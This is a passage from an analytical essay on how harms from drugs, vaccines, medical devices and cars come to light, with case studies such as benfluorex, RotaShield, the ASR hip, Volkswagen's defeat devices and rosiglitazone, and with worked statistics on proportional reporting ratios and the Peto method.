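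Neither test was much use for fen-phen, since damaged valves don't recover quickly. One Fargo patient had barely improved three months after stopping. The case rested on the valves' appearance under the microscope, which was identical to that of valves damaged by ergotamine or by carcinoid tumours. These tumours release the chemical messenger serotonin, and fenfluramine also acts by releasing serotonin. The patients therefore had a drug in common, a rare and distinctive injury, and a plausible mechanism linking the two. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argued that most anecdotal reports need formal verification but some are conclusive by themselves.

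### False alarms

The best evidence on how often case reports turn out to be right is still a small study, *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982). Venning, then a medical officer at the British health department, took all 52 apparent first reports of a drug reaction in four leading medical journals in 1963 and judged whether each was convincing as published. For those that were not, Venning searched textbooks, databases and the department's files for evidence from the following 18 years that confirmed the suspicion.

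| Type of report | Reports | Judged convincing or later verified |
|---|---|---|
| Planned investigations | 5 | 5 |
| Anecdotes where the cause was obvious, such as immediate or local reactions | 14 | 14 |
| Anecdotes with other good evidence, such as return on restarting or a known mechanism | 14 | 14 |
| Remaining anecdotes | 19 | 7 |

Venning counted 35 of the 47 anecdotal reports (74%) as valid. That figure is somewhat generous, because it includes 28 reports that Venning accepted on the original argument alone, without testing them against later evidence. The other 19 needed later evidence to confirm them, and only seven (37%) got it.

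The other 12 weren't necessarily wrong. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, and may have been real reactions too uncommon for anyone to publish a second case. The remaining four concerned common problems, such as hair loss in women on the contraceptive pill, and only a large comparative study could show whether the drug was responsible. Venning thought a regulator should not act on doubtful anecdotes alone, since up to two thirds might be false alarms, but should have explicit criteria for recognising convincing ones.

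A report does not seem to need many patients to be convincing. By the counts in Venning's tables, 15 of the 28 convincing reports described a single patient.

Editors of major journals had also chosen to print these reports, so the reports that regulators receive probably include more false alarms. The follow-up of journal reports from 1997 confirmed far fewer, but researchers had never properly checked most of those reports. Repeating Venning's exercise on a few thousand reports would be useful.

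### Harms that nobody reports

Most harms never reach a reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review of 37 studies, found that a median of 94% of reactions were missing from official reports, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. Many of the more serious reactions were missing too. In general practice, the median was 80% for these and 95% for all reactions, while in hospitals it was 95% for the more serious ones.

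*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4% were reported to the national programme. At an Australian hospital, 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions were reported, so low reporting isn't inevitable. Most of this research covers reactions that doctors already know about, and doctors may be more willing to report new ones.

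If a drug harms 50 people and 94% of the cases go unreported, three are reported. Three reports may be enough to reveal the harm if the illness is very rare and one person reads all of them. If one goes to the maker, one to a journal and one to a regulator, probably nobody will see a pattern. Clinicians and users therefore need to know where to send their reports, and whoever receives the reports must be able to combine them.

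Khalid, Temedie-Asogwa and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Pharmacists' Perspectives on Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, asked 151 hospital pharmacists in Texas and Pakistan what stops them from reporting adverse drug reactions. The Texas pharmacists ranked busy schedules, workload and complicated procedures highest. The pharmacists in Pakistan ranked lack of knowledge first and also feared retaliation from physicians. About half of the respondents had submitted no reports in the previous six months, although attitudes to reporting were generally positive. This was a small convenience sample, but the answers are believable because reporting takes time and brings the reporter very little benefit.

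Other harms go unreported because nobody suspects the product. A report that the contraceptive pill could cause heart attacks appeared in *The Lancet* in 1963. According to Venning, it took seven years for a study to verify the link and 13 for doctors generally to accept it. Long delays between exposure and harm have a similar effect, because the doctor who finds a tumour in a young woman has usually never met the doctor who gave her mother a hormone two decades earlier.

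### Benfluorex and the reports that went nowhere

France had its own version of the fen-phen disaster, and doctors there did send in reports. The drug company Servier began selling benfluorex in 1976 under the name Mediator, for diabetes and high blood fats. The body converts it into norfenfluramine, which is also the main active product of fenfluramine. *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), an official inquiry, found that normal doses of the two drugs produced about the same level of norfenfluramine in the blood. Once fenfluramine had left the market in 1997, there was good reason to watch benfluorex users for valve disease.

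On 10 February 1999 the regional drug-safety centre in Marseille received a report of valve disease in a benfluorex user, and it entered the case in the national database six days later. The drug-safety unit at the national agency then downgraded the link to "doubtful" without asking Marseille for the detailed documents the reporting doctor had supplied. A case of pulmonary hypertension (dangerously high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) followed in June, and fenfluramine was known to cause that condition too. Bensadon and colleagues concluded that the agency should have withdrawn the drug that year.

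Benfluorex stayed on sale for another ten years. A technical committee met 17 times between 1995 and 2005, but the question of withdrawing the drug because of its kinship with fenfluramine never reached the national commission's agenda. Spanish doctors published a valve case in 2003, and the independent drug bulletin Prescrire drew attention to it. The French system had five reports of valve disease by the end of 2005 and 12 by the end of 2008, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les faits et les spéculations*. The commission regarded them as a "weak signal", partly because most lacked a laboratory examination of the valve.

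Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, finally forced action on benfluorex. Her group first described five patients with pulmonary hypertension and one with severe valve disease, all of whom had taken the drug. They then reviewed the records of 682 patients admitted to their hospital with a leaking mitral valve and found 27 with no known cause. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010) compared these 27 with 54 similar patients whose valve disease had a known cause. Nineteen of the 27 had taken benfluorex, compared with three of the 54. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and earlier use of dexfenfluramine, the odds of having taken it were about 17 times as high in the unexplained cases (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83). The interval is wide because the study was small, but all three comparison patients who had taken the drug started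 it only after their diagnosis.

France suspended benfluorex on 30 November 2009. A report by the French social affairs inspectorate (IGAS, 2011) cited estimates of 500 to 2,000 deaths from the drug.

The agency's head, Jean Marimbert, said in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un suivi renforcé pour les patients traités par Mediator* that the problem became clear only with Frachon's report in late 2008, and that there had not been enough data to judge before then. This is hard to accept. Five or 12 reports would be weak evidence about an unfamiliar drug, but the agency already knew that fenfluramine damaged heart valves. Under the first-alert rule, credit for detecting the valve damage goes to the doctor who made the Marseille report more than ten years before the suspension. Frachon verified the damage, which took a good deal of persistence.

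### Patients and Essure

Patients can also report harms themselves. In the EU's reporting database, most of the growth in reports since the law changed in 2012 seems to come from non-serious reports by patients and other laypeople, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. Only the patient feels the symptom, but they usually know of just one case, which a doctor can easily attribute to something else.

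Essure, a permanent contraceptive from Bayer, consists of small metal coils that a doctor places in the fallopian tubes without an incision. The FDA approved it in 2002 based on studies with no comparison group. Women later complained of persistent pain, heavy bleeding and coils that had moved or pierced an organ. Pain and heavy periods are common anyway, so doctors at a single clinic might notice little wrong. In *Essure® present controversies and 5 years' learned lessons*, Câmara, de Castro Coelho and colleagues (2017) followed 274 women at one Portuguese hospital, and 98% said they would recommend the method.

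Women who had problems with the Essure contraceptive implant found each other online. *Social Support Among Women With Potential Essure-Related Complaints*, a study of one Facebook group, dates their safety concerns from 2015 onward. Doctors had already published scattered cases of some of these problems, including unintended pregnancies in 2007, but the women could compare experiences across many clinics, much as Crary's phone call brought together the cases from Fargo and Mayo. In *Care Pathways and Determinants in Essure® Contraceptive Implant Use and Removal*, French women who had their implants removed described poor information and gaps in medical follow-up, and some became activists.

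In 2016 the FDA ordered Bayer to run a comparative safety study of Essure, its permanent birth control implant, and to add a boxed warning. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the US on 31 December 2018, citing a fall in demand.

The FDA's database makes it hard to tell who originally reported a problem. In *Safety reporting of Essure medical device*, Zou, Davis and colleagues (2023) examined 4,994 reports about the device that the FDA received between January and October 2018. The manufacturer had submitted 90% of them, as the law requires when it learns of a serious injury. Only three reports named a physician as the reporter, and most of the rest listed the reporter's occupation as "other". Six of the ten reports that involved a death originated with lawyers, so lawsuits may have increased the number of reports.

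A patient group also can't show how common a harm is, since people without symptoms have no reason to join, and its existence doesn't show that the product is to blame. A Swedish Facebook group founded in 2014 is for women who believe that copper contraceptive coils have made them ill, a claim that remains contested, according to *On the verge between the scientific and the alternative*. Settling such a claim requires comparing users of the product with people who did not use it. A 2015 study of Essure made such a comparison and found that women with the device had about ten times the risk of another operation within a year as women who had undergone keyhole sterilisation.

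## Formal surveillance by regulators and manufacturers

Regulators and manufacturers pool reports from doctors and patients and screen them for harms reported unusually often with one product. They also search health records for harms that nobody has reported. Very few of the signals that Sartori and colleagues surveyed came from these searches, but the searches have been very useful for checking suspicions and measuring risks.

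### Screening reports

Since a database of reports doesn't show how many people used a product, analysts compare proportions of reports instead of rates of harm. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple way to do this with the UK's Yellow Card database. For a given drug and a given harm, the analyst sorts all the reports into four cells:

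| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio is then

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

The ratio is the share of the drug's reports that concern this harm, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, 12 of which describe liver failure, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, 600 of which describe liver failure. Then a = 12, b = 388, c = 600 and d = 99,400. Liver failure makes up 3% of the new drug's reports and 0.6% of the others, so the PRR is 5. If liver failure made up 0.6% of the new drug's reports too, only two or three of the 400 would describe it.

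Evans and colleagues treated a combination as a signal if it had at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more a little under 1 time in 20. The chi-squared value in the example is about 38.

These criteria produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998 when applied to the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, and another 13% probably came from the disease that the drug was treating. The remaining 17% needed further evaluation. That is about 82 signals, or five or six per drug, which human reviewers can manage. The many known reactions suggest that the method can find real ones, although doctors may report a reaction more readily once they know about it.

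The PRR also depends on what else people report about the drug, so a PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by five. Suppose newspapers write about a rash caused by the new drug, and 800 reports of rashes follow. The drug now has 1,200 reports, of which 12 (1%) describe liver failure, and the PRR falls to 1.7. The signal has disappeared, although the drug is just as dangerous to the liver as before. Slides from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, list this effect, called masking, among the problems with screening. They also warn of false signals in small datasets. The agency has replaced the PRR with a related method that pulls ratios towards 1 when they are based on few reports.

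Screening can reveal a pattern that no single reporter could see, but only among cases that somebody thought worth reporting.

### Searching health records

Health records include a patient's heart attack whether or not a doctor blames a drug, because the hospital bills the insurer either way. The FDA's Sentinel System, which began in 2016 after a seven-year pilot, uses insurance claims and other health data from many organisations. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025) describes how these organisations convert their data to a common format and run the FDA's standard queries themselves, so patients' records stay where they are. A separate American network, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, has done similar work for vaccines since 1990.

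Analysts can use such a system to test one suspicion, such as whether a particular drug causes bleeding, but that test can't find a harm that nobody has thought of. To look for unsuspected harms, they can compare the rates of hundreds or thousands of diagnoses after people start a drug and check for any that are higher than expected.

These open-ended searches have been disappointing. Norén and colleagues, who include staff of the FDA, the MHRA and the European Medicines Agency, describe three Sentinel studies, which covered semaglutide (for diabetes and obesity), erenumab (for migraine) and a version of filgrastim (which raises the number of white blood cells). The searches produced alerts that fitted the drugs' known effects, but reviewers judged none to be a new signal. Three drugs is a small sample, and perhaps none had an undiscovered harm.

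In the larger UK pilot, reviewers looked at about 500 statistical signals from primary-care records and closed more than 400 at the first check. They then investigated a small selection of the rest and found prescriptions for patients who should not have had the drug and delayed diagnoses, but no new adverse reactions. A European project called EU-ADR found a higher rate of false positives in a network of health records than in a collection of case reports.

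One likely reason for all these false positives is the number of comparisons. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 diagnoses for a drug that really causes five of them, and the search catches four. If each of the other 995 has a 2.5% chance of a false alert, there will be about 25 false alerts, and only 4 of the 29 alerts (14%) will be real. The analyst could demand stronger evidence before raising an alert, but would then miss more of the real harms.

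Poor coding also makes record searches less reliable. Doctors and hospitals enter diagnosis codes for treatment and billing, and a code for a heart attack may refer to an old one or to a suspected one that tests later ruled out. Norén and colleagues note that early research on record searches often relied on single medical terms. Researchers have since built and checked fuller definitions for several conditions, but a search for unexpected harms needs them for a very wide range of illnesses.

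A third problem is confounding. People who take a drug differ from people who don't, often because they are ill. Users of a diabetes drug will have more kidney disease than other people even if the drug is harmless. Sometimes a drug is prescribed for early symptoms of a disease that hasn't been diagnosed yet. If a patient takes painkillers for a backache that turns out to be caused by cancer, the records show painkillers followed by cancer. The delayed diagnoses in the UK pilot may have been cases of this.

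Finally, a doctor who writes a case report has usually examined the patient, considered other explanations and decided that the drug is a plausible cause. Case reports therefore reach analysts with many coincidences already screened out, unlike the results of a record search.

Some of the obstacles are administrative. The organisations that hold the data may require researchers to name each drug and outcome in advance, which is impossible when the aim is to find something unexpected. Approval can also take a long time, but half of the respondents to an industry survey that Norén and colleagues cite needed a rapid analysis within two weeks. In the same survey, 44% of companies said they already used evidence from health records to detect signals, so lack of use can't fully explain the shortage of published successes.

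### RotaShield

Surveillance has a much better record when people know what to look for. On 31 August 1998, the US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials of several rotavirus vaccines, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 given a placebo developed intussusception, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. In this condition, one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

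The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Anyone can send it a report, and manufacturers must report every adverse event they hear about. *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (Iskander, Haber and colleagues, 2004) states that VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between December 1998 and early June 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. CDC began a formal investigation on 27 May, after the ninth report, according to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001).

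By 7 July there were 15 reports of intussusception, and 12 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the first public warning, compared those 12 cases with the number expected by chance. The manufacturer, Wyeth, estimated that infants had received 1.5 million doses. Counting one week after each dose gives about 29,000 infant-years. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years, so about 15 infants would have fallen ill in those weeks anyway.

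The number of reports was therefore no higher than expected, but it was still worrying because VAERS misses many cases, so the true number was probably well above 15. Later work estimated that about half the cases had gone unreported. Most of the illnesses also came soon after the first dose. The timing isn't conclusive, since parents and doctors are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination.

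CDC also had early results from two sources that didn't rely on voluntary reports. As a condition of the licence, Wyeth was paying for a safety study at Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in northern California. The rate there was 314 per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination and 45 among unvaccinated infants. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. The two post-vaccination rates were similar, but the Kaiser rate was based on one case and the Minnesota rate on three.

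On 16 July 1999, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November, while acknowledging that the evidence did not establish that the vaccine was the cause. Postponement was sensible despite the weak evidence, because the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm, and better data would arrive within months.

Two studies with better data confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants in 19 states. The risk three to seven days after the first dose was 37 times as high as without the vaccine (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 110). In a study of 463,277 children in managed care, the risk increased 30-fold. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 infants vaccinated. Wyeth withdrew it in October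 1999.

I coded this discovery as formal surveillance because government staff found the link when they looked at the reports together. The trials also contributed, since the staff had learned from them which illness to watch for.

RotaShield's harm was also fairly easy to detect. Iskander and colleagues point out that it was distinctive, came soon after vaccination and affected about one in 10,000. The oral polio vaccine caused paralysis about once per 750,000 to 1.2 million doses, which is much harder to detect.

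### The ASR hip

The ASR hip implant caused a more ordinary kind of harm by failing too often. DePuy, a division of Johnson & Johnson, introduced two versions in Australia, one for hip resurfacing in 2003 and one for conventional hip replacement in 2004. Both had metal surfaces that moved against each other. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports that Australia did not require clinical evidence that a new hip design was safe or effective.

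Australia's association of orthopaedic surgeons runs a national registry of joint replacements with government support. The registry records which device each patient receives and whether the patient later needs a revision, an operation to repair or replace the device. The registry calls a resurfacing device an outlier if its revision rate is more than twice that of all other resurfacing devices combined and the difference is statistically significant.

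The registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006. It named that version an outlier in 2007 and both versions outliers in 2008 and 2009. DePuy withdrew them from Australia in December 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010, after seeing further data from the registry for England and Wales.

de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) later calculated the share of hips that needed revision within five years. For the conventional ASR it was 9.3% (95% confidence interval 7.3% to 11.9%), compared with 3.4% for other conventional hips. For the resurfacing version it was 10.9%, compared with 4.0% for other resurfacing devices. Surgeons may choose metal hips for different patients, which could distort the comparison. But the conventional ASR also did significantly worse than other conventional metal-on-metal hips, so the choice of patients is unlikely to explain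 much of the gap.

Few surgeons could have noticed this on their own. A surgeon who fitted 20 conventional ASR hips would see about two revisions within five years, on average. With other hips the average would be 0.7, but about 15% of surgeons would still see two or more, so a surgeon who saw two revisions would have little reason to blame the device.

Graves, the registry's director, calls the episode a success for Australian surveillance and says the early findings significantly reduced use of the device there. That is fair, but three years passed between the first published concerns and the withdrawal. About 93,000 people worldwide received an ASR hip. At the Australian failure rates, these hips would have led to about 5,500 to 6,400 extra revisions within five years. The registry could publish a warning, but it depended on surgeons elsewhere to read it and on DePuy to act on it.

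The two successes had three things in common that an open-ended record search usually lacks:

| | RotaShield | ASR hip |
|---|---|---|
| A defined outcome | Intussusception | Revision surgery |
| A known number of users | About 1.5 million doses | About 5,600 recorded operations |
| A comparison group | Infants who had not had the vaccine | Patients with other hips |

Studying a defined outcome avoids the problem of making thousands of comparisons, and doctors can confirm each case. Dividing the number of cases by the number of users gives a rate, and the comparison group shows whether that rate is too high. Screening by proportional reporting ratio (PRR) has no count of users and compares reports about a drug only with reports about other drugs.

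### Verification, measurement and common harms

A count of first alerts arguably leaves out most of what record searches do. During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, case reports from Israel and the US first suggested that mRNA vaccines could inflame the heart in young men, especially after the second dose. According to Norén and colleagues, American record systems then quickly supported the suspicion and measured the risk. Studies of whole populations in several countries confirmed it. Governments needed those measurements to decide whether to stop vaccinating young men, and they changed their vaccination programmes in response.

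The FDA also used records to investigate convincing reports of abnormal uterine bleeding in women taking anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Trials had included few women of reproductive age. The FDA found more severe bleeding among users than among other women, and the risk varied by drug. It then added the risk to the prescribing information for the newer anticoagulants.

RotaShield raised the question of whether its successors had the same problem. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia describes two studies that used large sets of health records. One, from a part of Sentinel, estimated the extra risk from the vaccine RotaTeq at 1.5 cases per 100,000 infants. The other used the Vaccine Safety Datalink and found no link with RotaTeq, but 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 for another vaccine, Rotarix. The RotaTeq results differ, which isn't surprising for a risk this small, but both studies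 suggest that the newer vaccines are safer than RotaShield, which case reports alone could not have shown.

Record searches may also be the best way to find harms such as heart attacks, which are so common that individual cases can't be attributed to a product. The ASR hip case shows that this can work, but the registry tracked a single outcome defined in advance. For open-ended searches of ordinary health records, Norén and colleagues still describe the advantage as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible, and past counts can't refute it because they leave out the harms that nobody found.

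### Monitoring by manufacturers

Manufacturers receive many reports before regulators do, and the law usually requires them to pass these on. In the US, most medical device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems, come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. Clinicians report much less. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm from a device, but only 17% had ever reported it.

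Manufacturers often miss the deadline for reporting adverse events to the FDA. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent to the agency between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived between one and six months after the company learned of the event, and 9.1% arrived after more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates.

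BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release about the study, says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes 685,000 reports without valid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, including 1,004 about deaths.

Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk devices. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so stricter enforcement against a few companies could prevent many delays. The study could not establish why companies reported late or whether the delays harmed anyone. Some delays may come from slow investigations or poor record-keeping, and others from reluctance to draw attention to a fault.

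A report is also of little use until someone reads it. The manufacturers in this study sent about 3,600 reports a day. In an earlier period, 2003 to 2007, the FDA documented a review within 60 days for far fewer than half of the reports it received, according to a government review cited in *From Registry to Reality* (Holtzman and Redberg, 2025).

The FDA has also started to search health records for device problems, but progress has been slow. Its programme began active surveillance in December 2024 with two devices, a scope for examining the upper gut and a robot-assisted device for gallbladder surgery. According to Holtzman and Redberg, the programme had published no safety results by November 2025. Such searches are difficult partly because American insurance claims identify each prescription drug by a standard code but often don't identify the model of an implant. An analyst could see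 that patients with artificial hips needed more operations, but not which hip was responsible. The Australian registry records the model, which is largely why it could find the problem with the ASR.

The EU gives manufacturers a broader duty. Since May 2021, every device maker has had to actively collect data on a product's safety and performance throughout its life. When a company finds a problem, it must notify the national regulator and issue a safety notice. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) collected notices that 20 countries, including some outside the EU, published from 2014 to 2024. It found 956 notices, but only 121 after removing duplicates. Many concerned electrical faults, batteries or software.

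A maker's engineers are well placed to find these faults, although we can't tell from a count of notices whether the engineers or a hospital noticed each fault first. The notices are also hard for doctors to use. Ren and colleagues had to gather them from separate national websites because the part of the EU's common database that should hold such information is behind schedule.

Modern pacemakers and defibrillators send data about their own condition to the manufacturer's systems, so the company may be able to detect a developing fault before the patient feels anything. AI developers have a similar advantage when they run their models on their own servers. But Slotwiner, Serwer and colleagues (2024) warn in *2024 HRS perspective on advancing workflows for CIED remote monitoring* that monitoring by manufacturers is limited by the companies' ability to observe and report failures. They propose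 adding detailed device data to patients' ordinary medical records and pooling the data, so that researchers could look for failures across everyone with a particular device model.

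## Outside researchers

Outside researchers can't make a company hand over data, so what they find depends on what they can get hold of. Engineers in West Virginia rented cars and measured their exhaust. Two researchers in Cleveland pooled trial results that a legal settlement had forced a drug company to publish. Cardiologists in Minneapolis counted device failures among their own hospital's patients.

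### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Anyone can rent a car and measure what comes out of its exhaust. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this with diesel cars. On the road, the cars emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog and aggravate asthma. Regulators had approved these models after testing them on rollers in a laboratory.

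The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that does research for regulators, decided to test American diesels too. It did not suspect cheating. John German of the ICCT told PBS News Hour that the group expected clean results, because the US had the strictest limits in the world, and wanted to show European authorities that low emissions were possible. The ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to its slides (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

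*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars: two rented and one from a private owner. The paper does not name the models, but they were a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. None showed a fault code. The team fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it on five Californian routes: a highway, a mountain road and the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, about 4,000 km. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.044 grams per kilometre.

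| Car | NOx on the five routes | NOx in the official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The laboratory results made the road results hard to dismiss. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, ran the Jetta and the Passat through the official test in the laboratory. At first the West Virginia team thought its equipment had gone bad, German told the Ann Arbor Observer, but it could find nothing wrong, and the BMW gave low readings. The team also checked the portable equipment against CARB's instruments. Cold engines emit more NOx, and only the laboratory test included a cold start, so that difference should have made emissions lower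 on the road. The equipment and passengers made the two Volkswagens about 10% heavier than the weight used in the official test, which is far too little to explain a 15-fold excess.

Daniel Carder, who led the team, told Kimball (*The research team that caught Volkswagen*, 2015) that the researchers could not tell whether they were seeing deliberate manipulation or a technical failure. Thompson and colleagues also limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested.

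The team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014, and the final report followed in May. The ICCT gave the data to CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It also sent Volkswagen a copy two days before publication, and the company thanked German for it.

The two regulators then tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For over 18 months, employees answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In December 2014 the company agreed to recall the cars for a software update, but the update did not fix the emissions. On 3 September 2015, with the regulators refusing to certify its 2016 diesels for sale, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official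 test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. Volkswagen had installed similar software in 11 million cars worldwide.

Official checks had not found Volkswagen's defeat devices. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that US manufacturers had to test cars again after selling them and that the EPA tested a few dozen more each year. Most of this testing took place in laboratories, where the software hid the cars' true emissions. US rules required road tests for heavy trucks but not for cars.

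I coded this discovery as outside research. Volkswagen's engineers had known about the software since designing it, but the company told nobody.

### Rosiglitazone

A drug is much harder for outsiders to test than a car, because a trial that can detect a rise in heart attacks may need thousands of patients and several years. The company that ran the original trials holds the results. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) began selling the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as Avandia in 1999. The FDA approved it because it lowered blood sugar, and the early trials were too small to show how it affected the heart.

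The data became public through a lawsuit about another drug. In 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for allegedly concealing trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children. As part of the settlement, GSK agreed to post summaries of its trials in an online registry. Lawsuits can also bring out documents through pre-trial disclosure, but anyone could search this registry.

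In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction*, Nissen and Wolski (2007) screened 116 trials and found 48 that met their criteria. Six of these had recorded no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths, so Nissen and Wolski analysed the other 42. Twenty-seven of the 42 had never appeared in a journal. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high with rosiglitazone as with other treatments or a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular deaths the ratio was 1.64, but the interval included 1 (0.98 to 2.74).

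Simply adding up the patients gives a different but misleading impression. There were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among 12,283 patients in the comparison groups (0.59%). But one long trial, ADOPT, supplied 41 of those 72 and had twice as many comparison patients as rosiglitazone patients.

Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which compares patients only with others in the same trial. For each trial, let O be the number of heart attacks in the rosiglitazone group, E the number expected there if the drug made no difference, and V the variance of O, which measures how much it could vary by chance. Summing over all the trials gives

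odds ratio = exp[Σ(O − E) / ΣV]

In ADOPT, 1,456 of the 4,351 patients took rosiglitazone. If the drug had no effect, they would be expected to have 22.8 of the trial's 68 heart attacks. They had 27, which is 4.2 more. V was about 14.9, so ADOPT alone gives an odds ratio of exp(4.2/14.9), or about 1.33.

A doctor could hardly have noticed an effect this small. About 0.6% of comparison patients had heart attacks, so a 43% increase means roughly one extra heart attack for every 390 patients during the trials.

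The evidence was also fragile, as Nissen and Wolski acknowledged. They had only summaries of the trial results, and most of the trials had no independent committee to confirm reported heart attacks. If such a check had ruled out three or four of the 86 heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone, the confidence interval would have included 1.

Critics also objected to leaving out trials with no heart attacks. In the Peto formula, such a trial has O, E and V all equal to zero, so it can't affect the result. This is reasonable for a relative risk, because a trial with no events provides almost no evidence about which group has more of them. But leaving these trials out makes the drug look more dangerous in absolute terms, since their patients took it without having a heart attack. Reanalyzing the data with a method that included them changed the odds ratio only modestly, to around 1.3,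 but the result was no longer statistically significant.

The FDA reacted quickly, then changed its mind twice. In May 2007 it advised patients to talk to their doctors, largely because of the Nissen and Wolski analysis, according to NEJM Clinician. Managed Healthcare Executive (2007) reported that the FDA initially called the risk unclear, but that its commissioner promised Congress stronger warnings in June. In September 2010 the FDA restricted the drug to patients who could not control their diabetes with other drugs, while European regulators suspended it. In November 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of its restrictions after an independent team re-examined RECORD, a GSK trial that tested the drug's effects on the heart in about 4,400 patients.

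RECORD left open whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of a heart attack. Its estimate was 1.14 times the risk for patients on other diabetes drugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 2007 paper's estimate of 1.43. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking rosiglitazone. Singh and Loke warn that, in a trial like this, counting patients in their original group after they stop taking the drug can make it look safer than it is. The increase in heart attacks therefore remains unverified, and the 2007 paper is better described as a credible warning than as a discovery.

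The 2007 meta-analysis linking the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) to heart attacks was not the first alert. In August 2006, its manufacturer, GSK, had given the FDA its own analysis of 42 trials, which found about 31% more cases of reduced blood flow to the heart, including heart attacks, among patients taking the drug. John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, had warned of possible heart risks at medical meetings as early as 1999 and wrote to the FDA in 2000. The credit therefore probably does belong to an outside researcher, but to Buse rather than to the meta-analysis.

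### Defibrillators and their leads

Hospitals know which device each patient received and what happened afterwards. Robert Hauser, a cardiologist at the Minneapolis Heart Institute, used this information to study implantable defibrillators and their leads. A defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with an electric shock, and the leads are the wires that connect it to the heart.

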